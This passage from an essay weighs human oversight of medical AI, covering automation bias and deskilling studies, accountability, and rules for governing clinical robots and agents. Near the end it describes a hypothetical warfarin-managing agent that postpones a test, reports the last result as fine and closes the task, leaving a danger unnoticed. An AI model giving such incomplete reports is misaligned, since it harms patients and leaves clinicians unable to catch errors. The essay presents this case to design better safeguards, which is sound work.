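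A study by Zeltzer and colleagues, cited by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, compared an AI with practising physicians in 461 real online visits. Raters judged the AI's recommendations optimal in 77 per cent of visits and the physicians' final decisions optimal in 67 per cent. Since these were telehealth visits, the physicians could not listen to a chest or press on an abdomen. It is unclear whether they had read the AI's advice before they decided. The study is therefore evidence that AI can do well when nobody physically examines the patient, but it doesn't show how the AI would compare with a doctor who does.

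### Accepted errors and fading skills

Overseers can accept bad advice too readily even if they also give good advice too little weight. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases and let them consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians averaged 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others, although all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically.

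These physicians had all the facts they needed to spot the errors. A reviewer who lacks the decisive fact would presumably do worse. But half the cases contained an error, far more than a good system would make. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have been better off without it. If errors are much rarer in practice, overseers may become less watchful.

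Reliance on AI could weaken the perception that overseers are supposed to supply. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. The share fell to 22.4 per cent afterwards in colonoscopies done without AI.

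The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. But if the doctors did lose some of their skill, the share of harmful errors that an overseer catches (*c*) would fall over time even if the model stayed the same. Prevatt worries that young engineers may never acquire the skill. A hospital could guard against both problems by having doctors do some procedures without AI and tracking what they find.

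Overseers can also lose the authority to object. Cambridge Judge Business School describes research by Paul Leonardi and Virginia Leavell on two planning organisations in the western United States that used the same AI tool, UrbanSim, to simulate how a region might develop over 20 years. At one, planners showed the public detailed 3D scenes and stressed how sophisticated the technology was. People began to treat the simulation as a description of what would happen, and cared less about what the planners said. The other organisation limited the detail, used charts and treated the tool as subordinate to the planners' judgement, and its planners kept their influence.

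Cambridge Judge Business School presents this as a lesson in how experts can keep their authority, which doesn't show that they made better plans. Still, an engineer who finds a crack in a beam needs the client to listen when she contradicts a polished report that the beam is sound.

### Reasons for oversight that don't depend on perception

Parsons and Rodman would want a clinician in charge even if a model had excellent sensors and made fewer mistakes than any doctor, because they think somebody must answer for the decision. They point out, UVA Research News reports, that clinical trials often leave out people with several illnesses or difficult social circumstances. A doctor may therefore have good reason to depart from the technically correct answer, and should take responsibility for doing so.

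They also think accountability is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. A remote reviewer who approves hundreds of answers a day would probably not meet that condition.

Accountability gives an injured patient someone who must explain what happened and perhaps pay compensation. That is valuable, but it doesn't show that oversight reduces errors. Parsons and Rodman suggest that accountability also affects decisions, because a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. Fear of blame may make a doctor think harder, but it may also lead them to order unnecessary tests and ignore a correct recommendation that would be difficult to defend.

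In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter credits Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, with asking whether it is fair to hold the physician liable when an AI that was right the last 20 times suddenly goes wrong. The AMA's governance framework offers a partial answer. According to Kallur, it would assign accountability based on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. On that principle, a reviewer who could not have discovered the woman's weak legs should bear little of the blame, and the hospital that gave the reviewer only the note should bear more.

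Patients' values are another reason for human involvement. In the Los Angeles Times, the surgeon James Weinstein, who also works for Microsoft, and the physician Ogan Gurel describe a retired teacher with an abnormal heart rhythm. An AI symptom checker had favoured an invasive procedure, and she arrived frightened and convinced she had no alternative. She most wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit her grandchildren. Medication and monitoring, which good evidence also supported, suited her better.

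A question might have revealed this, though better sensors would not have. A model can ask patients what matters most to them and take the answer into account, so the teacher's story is partly another example of missing information. Weinstein and Gurel's strongest point is that when the medical evidence is closely balanced, accuracy cannot settle which risks a person should accept. That gives the patient a right to choose, but it doesn't by itself entitle a doctor to overrule the model. A frightened patient may well still need someone to help her think through the choice.

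Neither argument shows that a human overseer lowers the rate of uncaught harm, and strictly requiring one can itself cause harm. The emergency physician who wrote the earlier Los Angeles Times article argues that most Americans are choosing "between AI and nothing", not between AI and a trusted family doctor. He has joined a company that sells medical AI, which is a reason for caution. But his comparison matters because a patient who can't get an appointment gets neither oversight nor treatment.

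### When the system moves the patient

Overseers have much less time to stop a robot than to reject written advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, predicts that for now robots will mostly perform limited tasks, such as suturing, on their own during procedures that clinicians supervise.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, propose a rule for deciding how much a robot may do. It must first show that it is competent. After that, its authority depends on whether people could recover from its plausible failures, which they break down into four conditions:

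1. **Detectability:** someone or something can tell that the action is going wrong.
2. **Interruptibility:** they can stop it in time.
3. **Reversibility or compensability:** they can undo the action, or treat its effects.
4. **Bounded consequences:** the harm stays within limits even if the other safeguards fail.

In their example, a robot repositions a patient in bed. If the planned action does not meet these conditions, the hospital must restrict the robot, redesign it or refuse to authorise it.

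Suppose the patient has a breathing tube, and it catches on the bed rail as the robot turns her. A nurse beside the bed may see the tube tighten, while a supervisor watching a camera feed from the other side may not. Stopping the robot helps only if it can hold her safely halfway through the turn. If the tube comes out, turning her back won't replace it, so someone who can replace it needs to be nearby. Limiting how far and how forcefully the robot moves could reduce the damage.

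The argument from perception is stronger here than for written advice, because detecting the failure requires current evidence from the bedside. But a person doesn't have to detect it, since a force sensor on the tube might stop the robot before the nurse could react. Liu and Liu argue that human control belongs where it can affect the outcome. For a very fast movement, that may be before the movement starts, when a nurse can check the tube and refuse permission.

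Slow actions can also become hard to correct. In a companion paper, *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, Liu and Liu (2026) distinguish between reversing an action and recovering a patient's care. They imagine an AI agent that manages a traveller's warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular tests. The agent postpones a test, continues the dose, reports that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each step may be defensible, but if closing the task removes the only reminder to test, the patient's blood could become dangerously thin without anyone noticing.

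A doctor who can overrule the agent would be little help if nothing prompted her to look. The missing test resembles the blank in the woman's chart. Liu and Liu insist that software should treat a missing result as uncertainty, not as evidence that the patient is well. They propose that a separate system track overdue tests and automatically restrict what the agent may do until a clinician has reviewed the case.

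Both papers are conceptual, and their authors acknowledge that the proposals still need testing. A hospital could start by rehearsing failures with a dummy in the bed and recording whether the nurse, the remote supervisor or the force sensor stops the robot first.
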